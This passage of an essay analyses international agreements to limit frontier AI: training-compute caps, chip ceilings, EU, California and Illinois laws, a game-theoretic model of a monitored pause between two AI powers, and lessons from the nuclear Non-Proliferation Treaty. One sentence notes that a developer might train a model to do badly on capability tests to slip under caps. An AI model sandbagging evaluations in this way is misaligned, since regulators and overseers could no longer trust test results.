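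The rules also differ in how easily states could check them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study security processors that would sit beside AI chips and prove what the chips had been used for. They think such devices could verify a cap on training FLOP relatively easily. A cap on all the chips in data centres would not need them, because tracking the chip supply would be enough. But the cap on chips would restrain a leading state more, and Aarne and Petrie admit that giving up a significant technological advantage is "a big ask" of states.

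### Models trained before the limit

Now suppose the two states don't start with the same models, because Alder trained a 10²⁷ FLOP model the year before the treaty. Alder could keep using it, as owners of existing models could under the MIRI agreement, but Birch could not train one of its own.

Asking Alder to delete the model would not be enough. As Barnett points out, developers normally save many checkpoints during training and hold copies on many chips, so Alder could not show that it had deleted every one. A developer could also try to extract a copy from its own secure hardware, which would be much easier for it than for an outsider.

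Sharing the model is more promising. Aarne and Petrie suggest that leading states could give others access at a reasonable market price. If the model ran only on chips with the security processors they propose, Birch could use it privately, and Alder could not take it back. Birch would be unable to copy the model or remove its safeguards. This would reduce Birch's disadvantage, although Alder's developer would lose its exclusive product and Birch would still be a customer. The chips would also have to withstand attacks by states, which current commercial designs probably would not.

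Without sharing, the advantage could carry over into later models. Alder's developers could use the old model to write training data for a smaller, legal one, which is known as distillation. They could also train the old model further, as far as the treaty allowed. Birch's developers could distil the old model too if Alder sold access to it, though Alder could prohibit this in the terms of sale.

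Domestic law also gives existing models some protection. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. A company that released its first model after 2 August 2025 had no such grace period. This advantage is temporary, but a permanent cap on training could protect the owners of existing models for as long as those models remained useful.

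### Better algorithms

Better algorithms loosen a cap fixed in FLOP, and they loosen it most for the developers who improve fastest. Suppose Alder's researchers reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett collects. Birch has fewer researchers, and its efficiency grows 1.5-fold each year. After three years, a legal run of 10²⁶ FLOP in Alder would match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at today's efficiency, which is more than the forbidden run in the original example. In Birch it would match a run of 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same limit would then allow Alder eight times as much effective compute as Birch.

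Alder's higher learning rate is an assumption. Birch might nearly match it by reading Alder's published papers, hiring its researchers and studying its open models. But the leading American companies no longer publish many of their training methods, and a treaty that made compute scarcer would give them another reason to keep those methods secret.

A state with more chips can also improve its algorithms faster. Aarne and Petrie argue that it could run more AI research assistants, which would find better algorithms, and those would produce better assistants. A cap on training FLOP would slow this cycle but not stop it.

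One remedy is to lower the cap over time. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. If the cap fell by two-thirds each year, it would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, which Alder could reach in less than three hours and Birch in about two days.

At signing, Birch's largest 100-day run was only 1.7 times the cap, and three years later it would be 47 times the cap. Alder's would be more than 900 times the cap, so Alder would still give up more in absolute terms. But Birch would have accepted a treaty that hardly affected it, then found itself forbidden to do most of what its chips could do. Its government might reasonably ask for a say in each revision, or for compensation as the cap falls. Birch would also face a lower cap largely because of improvements made by Alder's researchers.

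### Running models

Running a model also takes chips, and a limit on training doesn't restrict that use. Suppose Alder and Birch have the same model and each working copy needs eight chips. Alder could run 125,000 copies at once and Birch 6,250. If the copies wrote software, searched for weaknesses in foreign networks or designed drugs, Alder would get about 20 times as much work done. A training cap might widen the gap at first, because Alder could use the chips freed from giant training runs to run more copies.

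Extra chips can improve the quality of the work as well as the amount. Many current models "reason" before they answer, and they usually do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer. Barnett warns that longer reasoning might make existing models dangerous without any further training. He adds that this might require large clusters, which his regime would already monitor. In that case inspectors could at least watch for it, but Alder would have far more such clusters than Birch.

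One response is to limit what models can do instead of the compute used to train them. Aarne and Petrie discuss caps on the results of capability tests, which would do more than caps on inputs such as compute to stop one state's models from becoming more capable than another's. Caps on test results would be hard to enforce, since a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests. They would also leave Alder free to run 20 times as many copies of a permitted model, or more if its algorithms were more efficient.

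A ceiling on total chips deals with this more directly, because it covers both training and inference. But AI companies earn their money from inference, and hospitals, schools and factories rely on it to use AI. Alder might agree to give up its largest training runs to avoid a catastrophe but still refuse to disconnect 95% of the chips that serve its customers. Birch may care less about owning chips than about reliable access to good models. If Alder sold that access freely, part of Birch's disadvantage would disappear, at least until Alder stopped selling.

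### Compute tests and revenue tests

A per-run cap can apply directly to every developer in a state. In the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, for example, each party promises not to allow forbidden training by "any entity within its jurisdiction", so a start-up and a giant company face the same ban. Under a national ceiling on chips, Alder's government would have to decide which companies kept theirs. It could cut every company's chips by the same proportion, hold an auction or favour one company, and the treaty's equal treatment of states would not protect the companies that lost out.

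Existing laws regulate developers without capping their training, but they differ in how they treat size. The EU relies mainly on compute. The AI Act's presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP applies whatever the developer's revenue. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

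A provider above the threshold can contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

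California and Illinois add a revenue test to a higher compute threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The developer counts as a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Without the affiliate rule, a large company could avoid the revenue test by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

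Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a company with $20 billion each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In California, both must:

- publish a basic report when they release the model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and from retaliating against employees who report dangers

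Only the larger company must also publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks, report the results of its risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and risk plans become compulsory a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

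The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same two tests as California. Large developers would share the cost of administering the law, and only they would face its civil penalties for breaking the safety rules, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The start-up would have to report a critical incident within 72 hours but wouldn't face these penalties if it failed to.

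Both laws also apply to developers outside their states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. A French or Chinese company could therefore have to comply with a size test that American state legislators chose.

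### Do uniform costs favour large firms?

Part of the cost of complying with a safety law is the same for every developer. Suppose lawyers, testers and auditors cost $5 million a year. That is 0.025% of revenue for the company with $20 billion and 10% for the start-up with $50 million. A large company might welcome such a rule because it burdens new competitors more. The California legislators wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*.

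The best reply is that compliance costs little compared with training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at the efficiency assumed for Alder and Birch. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. Spending $5 million on safety adds less than 4%, so a developer that can afford the run can also afford to comply. The reply is much weaker at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, where a run would cost only $14 million and the same $5 million would add more than a third.

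The complaint will also apply to more developers as chips improve. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the EU's lower threshold within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to raising it.

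Raising a threshold keeps the law focused on the leading developers, but it is safe only if the models it exempts are harmless. A model does not become less dangerous when someone builds a stronger one. Anyone who fears what a 10²⁵ FLOP model can do would want the threshold to fall as algorithms improve, even if the rules then cover smaller companies. Shared testing facilities or public subsidies would be a better way to help those companies than an exemption.

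### Do revenue tests exempt dangerous small developers?

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. At $2 per chip-hour, a start-up with $200 million from investors and no sales could pay for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. If its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the harm would not depend on the developer's revenue. A small company may also have fewer safety staff and more pressure to release a model before its money runs out. The California legislators acknowledged part of this problem in the act, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

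Defenders of the revenue test can reply that it reduces a small developer's duties without removing them. The start-up must still report incidents, publish basic information about its model and not retaliate against whistleblowers. If its product succeeds, its revenue will probably pass $500 million and it will take on the heavier duties. In Illinois it would then have 90 days to hire an auditor, or until the start of 2028 if that is later. The largest companies also have the most users and, for now, most of the strongest models, so a regulator with few staff might sensibly begin with them.

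This is a fair defence of a first law, but it works less well for severe risks. An incident report is filed after something has gone wrong, while a published risk plan and an audit are supposed to prevent it. The EU's power to designate a model by its capabilities is a better safeguard, provided the Commission learns about the model in time.

In a treaty, a revenue test could also miss government laboratories. A military laboratory with 100,000 chips might have no sales because the government pays for it. A state could move its most dangerous work into such a laboratory and still comply with the treaty, while its commercial rivals abroad underwent audits. If negotiators wanted lighter duties for small developers, they could measure size by the chips a developer controls or rents, which would cover both companies and government laboratories.

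## What do models of rivalry say about agreements between unequal powers?

In the earlier example, Alder could finish a forbidden training run in about a month, while Birch would need more than a year and a half. Whether two such states would sign and keep an agreement also depends on what each expects to gain and how likely cheating is to succeed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) combines these elements in a model of a pause between two AI powers. The paper is a preprint by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, who chose its payoffs for illustration. Its dates show which changes make an agreement easier or harder to keep, but they are not forecasts.

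### Two countries pause together

In the model, a leader and a follower both stop training more capable models and continue their safety research. Both have the same duty. Gan gives each possible outcome a value, and in the baseline the values are the same for both countries:

| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | T | 3.2 |
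| Both pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | S | 0.6 |

These values assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out, so each gets 2. They also assume that a pause costs 0.2 and carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, while a race costs 0.8 and carries a 40% chance. A pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

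Without monitoring, a country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance, although both would prefer a mutual pause, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

Monitoring can change the outcome. Gan describes it with four symbols:

- *m* is the monitoring rate, the average number of findings per month if a country is cheating. At a rate of 0.05, the first finding takes 20 months on average.
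- *w* is the response window after a country's secret advance, in months.
- *η* is what each country pays per unit of *m*. The baseline is 27.
- *ξ* is the temptation to cheat, which equals ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]. The baseline is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

The chance that cheating is found within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). If it is found, the rival resumes development and both countries get the value of a race, R. The threat to resume is credible because the rival does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting (0.6). If the cheating is not found, the cheat gets T. Cheating stops being worthwhile once *m* is at least ξ/w.

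Each country also has to pay ηm for the monitoring, and it will sign only if the pause is still worth at least as much as a race. That requires *m* to be no more than (C − R)/η. An agreement has to pass both tests for both countries:

max(ξ/w) ≤ m ≤ min((C − R)/η)

The left side is the rate that deters the country with the stronger reason to cheat, and the right side is the rate that the country with less to gain will still pay for.

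At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, and Gan assumes a 12-month window for the leader too. Deterrence then needs a rate of at least 0.383/12 = 0.0319. The countries would accept a rate of up to 1.5/27 = 0.0556, so the agreement is possible, at a cost of 0.86 to each.

The deterrence is fairly weak. A country that cheated would face only a 32% chance of detection in time, which is enough to deter it because the risk of ending up with a payoff of 1.0 cancels out the gain from a payoff of 3.2. A government might still find a 68% chance that a secret advance would succeed intolerable. By Gan's formula, reducing that chance to 10% would take a rate of 0.19 and lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Even where the agreement is possible, a race remains an equilibrium, because neither country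 wants to pause if it expects the other to advance.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

The follower starts six months behind, which is close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found between Chinese models and the American frontier since 2023 (cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). The follower needs 12 months to close this gap because it gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. As it approaches a leader that has stopped, it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research. Gan takes the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and infers the 81% from it, so neither figure was measured.

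The pause stops training but does not stop the countries from buying chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that begins to cheat later closes the same gap faster. The monitoring has to become more intense to keep up:

| Months into the pause | Follower's window (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Cost to each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
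| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Racing becomes preferable when the window falls to 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556), which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's window reaches that length at month 18.9. Plans with longer pauses, such as the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would need something to delay that point.

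Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If the leader needs a month to resume development, the agreement ends earlier, in month 14.8. Gan also considers requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research. The follower would have to change more because it starts with the weaker programme. This requirement makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, and the pause lasts until month 25.5.

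A ceiling on the total number of chips might help even more. Gan does not model one, but his result depends on the follower's research capacity continuing to grow. If the treaty froze the chip stock, that growth would no longer shrink the window, although better algorithms still could.

The dates also depend on what counts as a decisive advance. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower overtakes it. Yet in his baseline, a leader that waits the full 36 months and then resumes still reaches the most advanced stage first. If only that stage mattered, a breakout by the follower would not be decisive. The assumption makes more sense if a country could use a temporary lead quickly, for example to attack its rival's networks.

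The prospects for cooperation also depend on the assumed risks. In Gan's longer scenario, the chance of catastrophe in a race is 80%, twice the figure used for the table of values. The leader would at first rather wait than join the race, so its threat to resume is not credible. Cooperation in this scenario is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### Rivals of equal power

An agreement becomes harder to keep as the follower grows stronger. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.0. It no longer depends on the leader's ideas, so it does not slow down as it gets closer. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which would cost each country about 2.3, more than the gain of 1.5. The agreement therefore cannot start at the baseline cost of monitoring, though it could at half that cost.

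If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. In Gan's analysis, how long an agreement can last then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible. If it takes 12 months of progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, it can last until month 22.8.

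Gan finds that a uniform pause is harder to sustain between equal powers. Both countries have the same duty to pause in every case, and Gan changes only how much compute and capability they have, so the finding is not evidence for treaties with unequal duties.

A treaty can still affect the balance of power, depending on where it sets the ceiling. The follower's catch-up time depends on its own compute, the leader's ideas and the size of the gap, not on how many chips the leader has. An equal ceiling that cuts Alder to Birch's 50,000 chips would therefore not help Birch catch up sooner. Birch would catch up sooner under a ceiling of 200,000 if it bought enough chips to reach it. But the lower ceiling would leave Alder with less compute to stay ahead if the agreement collapsed.

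Unequal stakes also shorten the agreement when they favour the leader. If the leader holds 60% of the strategic control under both a pause and a race, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more to win by cheating. The agreement's last possible date then moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9. If the leader holds 45%, the date moves to month 25.7. A treaty that preserves the leader's advantage may therefore have to offer the follower something else.

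### Unequal inspection under an equal pause

In Gan's model, the countries accept the same monitoring rate, although only the follower needs the higher rate after the pause begins. The following calculation uses Gan's numbers for month 24 but is not his. It assumes that the cost of 27 per unit of *m* covers monitoring one party, so a lower rate for the leader saves money.

| Arrangement at month 24 | Rate for the leader | Rate for the follower | Leader pays | Follower pays | Do both accept? |
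|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rate | 0.0667 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 1.80 | No |
| Different rates, each pays for its own monitoring | 0.0319 | 0.0667 | 0.86 | 1.80 | The follower refuses |
| Different rates, cost split equally | 0.0319 | 0.0667 | 1.33 | 1.33 | Yes |

Each country gains 1.5 from the pause before subtracting the cost of monitoring. Under the common monitoring rate, both would lose by signing. If each country is monitored only as much as deterrence requires and the two split the total cost, each has a net gain of about 0.17. This arrangement could last until about month 28, based on interpolation between Gan's dates.

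Under the agreement, the follower accepts about twice as much inspection as the leader for the same pause, and the leader pays about 47% of the follower's bill. Both unequal terms are necessary, because the total would be too high if the inspection rates were equal, and the follower would refuse without the leader's money.

The result is sensitive to the leader's 12-month window, which Gan assumes rather than derives. If that window also shrinks as the leader buys chips, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the window falls to 3.86 months by month 24. The leader would then need to be monitored at a rate of 0.099, which is higher than the follower's rate. If the countries split the cost, each would pay 2.24, so the deal would fail. If a decisive advance takes 18 months of progress, each would pay 1.69, which is still too much. In that case, different rates for the two countries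 would keep the agreement going only about two months longer than a common rate.

The saving would also be smaller if most of the cost went on shared equipment, such as satellites, because inspecting one country less would not make the satellites cheaper. The calculation shows that unequal duties could rescue an agreement in some conditions, but it omits resentment, which is the main reason to expect that they might damage one. A follower that hated being inspected more closely than the other party might refuse an agreement with a margin of 0.17.

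### Treaties that nobody can enforce

Gan's game has only two players, so it cannot show what other states would do. The economist Scott Barrett points out in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that no authority can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it. If the others cooperate, each country does better by staying out and enjoying the benefits for free. A treaty therefore lasts only if its terms make membership worthwhile.

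Suppose there are ten identical states. A state that restrains itself loses 4 but gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten restrain themselves, each ends up with 10 − 4 = 6. But a state that left while the other nine continued would get 9.

A treaty among five of them is more durable. Each member gets 5 − 4 = 1, and if one left, the other four would gain nothing by continuing and would stop, so no member wants to leave. But a sixth state has no reason to join, because it would get 2 inside the treaty and already gets 5 outside. Five members might be a respectable result for pollution, but a five-member AI treaty could be useless if one of the other five states had enough chips to train a dangerous model.

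The members could pay the sixth state to join. But if the states are identical, each payer would rather leave and be paid too. Payments are more practical when states differ, since a state with a great deal at stake cannot easily pretend that it needs to be paid to join.

The theory is less clear on whether differences between countries help without payments. According to a summary by Yoko Sakamoto, Barrett found in 2001 that strong asymmetry between countries can reduce free-riding, and that payments among members can enlarge a treaty. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, a later modelling paper, found that asymmetry makes little difference to the scope of cooperation without payments. Both results are consistent with a treaty that sets the same limit for everyone and compensates the states that gain least from it.

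Payments can also help in Gan's two-country case. Suppose both countries accept the same monitoring rate, and the leader pays the follower 0.2 at the end if both have complied. This calculation is again not Gan's, but it keeps his 12-month window for the leader. With the payment, the pause is worth 2.7 to the follower and 2.3 to the leader. At month 24, a common monitoring rate of 0.045 would deter both, at a cost of about 1.2 each. Both sign because their gains from the pause, 1.7 for the follower and 1.3 for the leader, exceed that cost.

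The payment makes cheating less attractive to the follower, so the treaty needs less monitoring. But this works only if a follower that cheats loses the money. A payment on signing would help persuade the follower to join but would not deter it from cheating. The follower also has to believe that the leader will pay. A third party could hold the money until the inspectors have reported.

This bargain is asymmetric even though its limits and inspections are equal. It may cause less resentment than unequal inspection would, although some governments might still dislike depending on a rival's money.

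### When inspection is itself a threat

The main drawback of monitoring may be the information it reveals rather than its expense. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat the budget for inspectors as negligible beside the cost of an arms race. In Gan's model, a monitoring cost that low would make the agreement much more durable. But Coe and Vaynman think inspection may also reveal information that helps a rival win a conflict, a risk that Gan leaves out.

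They model a state that could arm and another that monitors it. An agreement has to satisfy two requirements:

- Inspection must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive.
- It must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

An agreement with inspections is possible only if one side can safely allow enough inspection to reassure the other. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm.

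Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran both his personal security and the concealment of weapons. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

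In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were, and the First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers managed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count, but they failed to limit aircraft, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to restrict the military uses of a technology without giving up the valuable civilian ones.

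A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but its chips can serve hospitals one week and train a military model the next. An inspector has to look inside to know which they are doing.

The same inspection clause can therefore expose states unequally. Coe and Vaynman contrast a state with a free press and privately run sites with a secretive state whose army runs them. Inspectors would learn much more that is sensitive in the secretive state. A leading AI power also worries that inspectors could learn its training methods. In Gan's model, halving the flow of ideas to the follower lengthens its catch-up time from 12.0 to 14.9 months, so an inspection that leaked methods would shorten that time. The follower might fear that inspectors would discover how far behind it is.

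One solution is to require the same standard of proof from both states but let the methods differ. A military site might rely on sealed devices that report only whether the chips are running prohibited training, while a commercial site might admit inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles used a similar approach. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. Its negotiators later devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was banned without revealing details of permitted missiles.

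A neutral inspectorate that reported only on compliance would also help, if both sides trusted it. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state may doubt the inspectorate's impartiality. That would be a serious problem for an agency staffed mainly by one side's allies.

### Promises from a state that is getting stronger

Inspection cannot solve a further problem, which is what states will later do with power they acquire legally. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why two states may fight even when each knows everything about the other. Both would prefer a peaceful bargain, but the state gaining power cannot bind itself to honour it once it is stronger.

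Suppose Alder and Birch divide benefits worth 1 a year, and a conflict would permanently destroy 20% of them. Today, Alder would have a 0.8 probability of winning a conflict, so fighting would be worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year to Alder and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to Birch. A treaty then requires Alder to destroy most of its chips, which makes the odds even.

Birch could now get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year by fighting, so it would not settle for less. That leaves Alder at most 0.6, which is below the 0.64 it could have secured by fighting earlier. Both would have been better off than after a war if Birch had promised to let Alder keep 0.7 for ever and had kept its word. But Alder has no reason to believe that promise, so it fights or breaks the treaty while it is ahead.

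If the treaty had raised Birch's chance of winning only to 0.4, Birch could have demanded no more than 0.32, leaving Alder 0.68, and Alder would have complied. When states are patient, the weakening state will tolerate a shift in the chance of winning of up to *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the benefits that a conflict would destroy. This limit is 0.25 in the example, and it rises as conflict becomes more destructive.

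An equal ceiling is therefore risky if it removes a large advantage in one step. Powell discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that provides military power. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the states keep bargaining, but a large shift can lead to war. A slow series of cuts would probably be safer in an agreement on chips too. A fixed ratio that favoured Alder would also limit the shift in power.

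Nobody knows how much the balance of power depends on AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a rapid advance could give one state a decisive advantage. They add that AI is hard to count and its capabilities are hard to measure, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. They also report Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If he is right, a leading state would lose less security by accepting an equal ceiling.

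An asymmetric bargain has its own commitment problem. Suppose Birch stops training large models and Alder continues under supervision, promising to share the benefits later. Alder becomes stronger while Birch waits, and by the time the benefits are due, Birch may have no way to make Alder keep its word. Birch would be safer if it received the benefits as it gave up its own programme, for instance as a copy of Alder's model that Alder could not take back.

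## Why has a nuclear treaty with two classes of states lasted?

Most countries have already accepted a bargain like Birch's, in which they give something up immediately in return for benefits that stronger states promise to provide later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members from acquiring them. States have complained about this inequality since the treaty began, yet nearly every state has joined and only one has left.

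### What each class of states promised

Ireland proposed a treaty at the UN in 1961, fifteen years after the Baruch Plan for international ownership of nuclear technology. Brazil, India and Nigeria were among the countries that negotiated it, but the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the text in private and regularly rejected proposals from non-aligned states, according to *Durable institution under fire?*, a study of how the treaty has fared as the balance of power has changed. A Brazilian diplomat at the talks recalled that "it was clear that they wanted to push it through".

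Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualified. No later test counts, so India's explosion in 1974 did not make it a nuclear-weapon state in the treaty's sense. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office, has the full text, and Lee and Nacht (2020) outline the exchange at its centre. The main articles treat the two classes as follows:

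| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not hand over nuclear weapons or help other states to make them | Must not make, receive or otherwise acquire them |
| III | Need not accept inspection at home | Must accept inspection of all their nuclear material |
| IV | May use nuclear energy, and must help to spread peaceful technology | The same |
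| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | The same, though they have no nuclear weapons to give up |
| VIII | Each can veto an amendment | No veto, unless they sit on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| X | May leave with three months' notice | The same |

The non-nuclear states' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons is precise, takes effect immediately and is checked by inspectors. Article VI, which covers disarmament, sets no deadline or warhead limit and doesn't provide for inspections. The treaty's supporters could call it a graduated obligation, since every state is supposed to end up without nuclear weapons, but the five recognized nuclear-weapon states never agreed to a timetable. In January 2025, the nine nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 warheads, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to a Stockholm research institute's figures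 cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

A state without nuclear weapons still had good reasons to join. Its neighbours would also forgo them, which might matter more to it than the American arsenal. Some states also wanted reactors. Indonesia showed little interest in the treaty for much of the 1970s, until it sought nuclear power and found that American export rules put non-members at a disadvantage. Its research minister, B. J. Habibie, told parliament in 1978 that ratification would open the way to talks on foreign aid, especially nuclear technology.

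Other states wanted protection. Japan signed in 1970 but did not ratify until 1976, partly because China had tested a bomb and had not joined. The Ford administration helped overcome opposition to ratification by reaffirming that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear or conventional attack. The NPT does not include that guarantee, so its terms are an incomplete record of what some members received for joining.

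### Inspection of one class

The IAEA checks that treaty members without nuclear weapons do not divert material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. Requiring inspections only in these states has some logic, because the treaty does not prohibit the five nuclear-weapon states from having warheads. But inspection also has commercial costs. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan worried that it would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and the United States and Britain responded by offering to open civilian sites of their own to inspectors. All five nuclear-weapon states now voluntarily accept some inspection.

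Iraq built a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors examine the whole fuel cycle and visit at short notice. By October 2021, 137 states had concluded one. *Durable institution under fire?* reports that inspectors have never caught a state cheating while it had a protocol in force. The new burdens fell mostly on states that were already under inspection, while the five nuclear-weapon states took on no comparable new duty to disarm.

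### How the bargain became permanent

The NPT initially ran for 25 years, so its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely without a vote. In the same package, they agreed to strengthen the review conferences held every five years, to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and to work for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

Reif (2013) finds it hard to imagine that the non-nuclear states would have agreed if the five nuclear states had denied any obligation to disarm. That is plausible, but the United States also lobbied hard and had unusual influence so soon after the Soviet Union's collapse.

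When the non-nuclear states agreed to make the treaty permanent, they gave up their best means of pressure, the threat to let it expire. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. The weapons-free zone in the Middle East does not exist either. Powell's problem of promises from a strong state applies here, because the non-nuclear states had already bound themselves permanently and could only wait for the nuclear states to keep their promises.

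### Fewer nuclear states than people feared

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them, although more than 30 have explored the option. The nine are the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognizes, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. By 2021 the NPT had 190 members, and the only states outside it were those last four and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011.

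The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, gives the optimists' case in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* The argument is that members exchange information that reduces uncertainty about their neighbours, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea complicates this argument because it built its plutonium plants as a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

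North Korea's government blamed its withdrawal on American hostility and accused the inspectors of serving Washington. Five other states' legal right to the bomb was not its main reason for leaving, so its exit is weak evidence that unequal status drives members out. The exit is better evidence that a state can use membership to prepare for a breakout. The United States proposed a stricter withdrawal clause at the 2010 Review Conference but got little support from other states, including China and Russia. The MIRI draft tries to prevent the same tactic by requiring states to surrender their large clusters before they leave.

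Kennedy's warning is also a poor baseline for judging the treaty's effect. He was extrapolating from how many countries could build a bomb, and a country that can build one may not want to. Some of the countries he worried about would probably not have built one even without a treaty.

### Did the treaty do the work?

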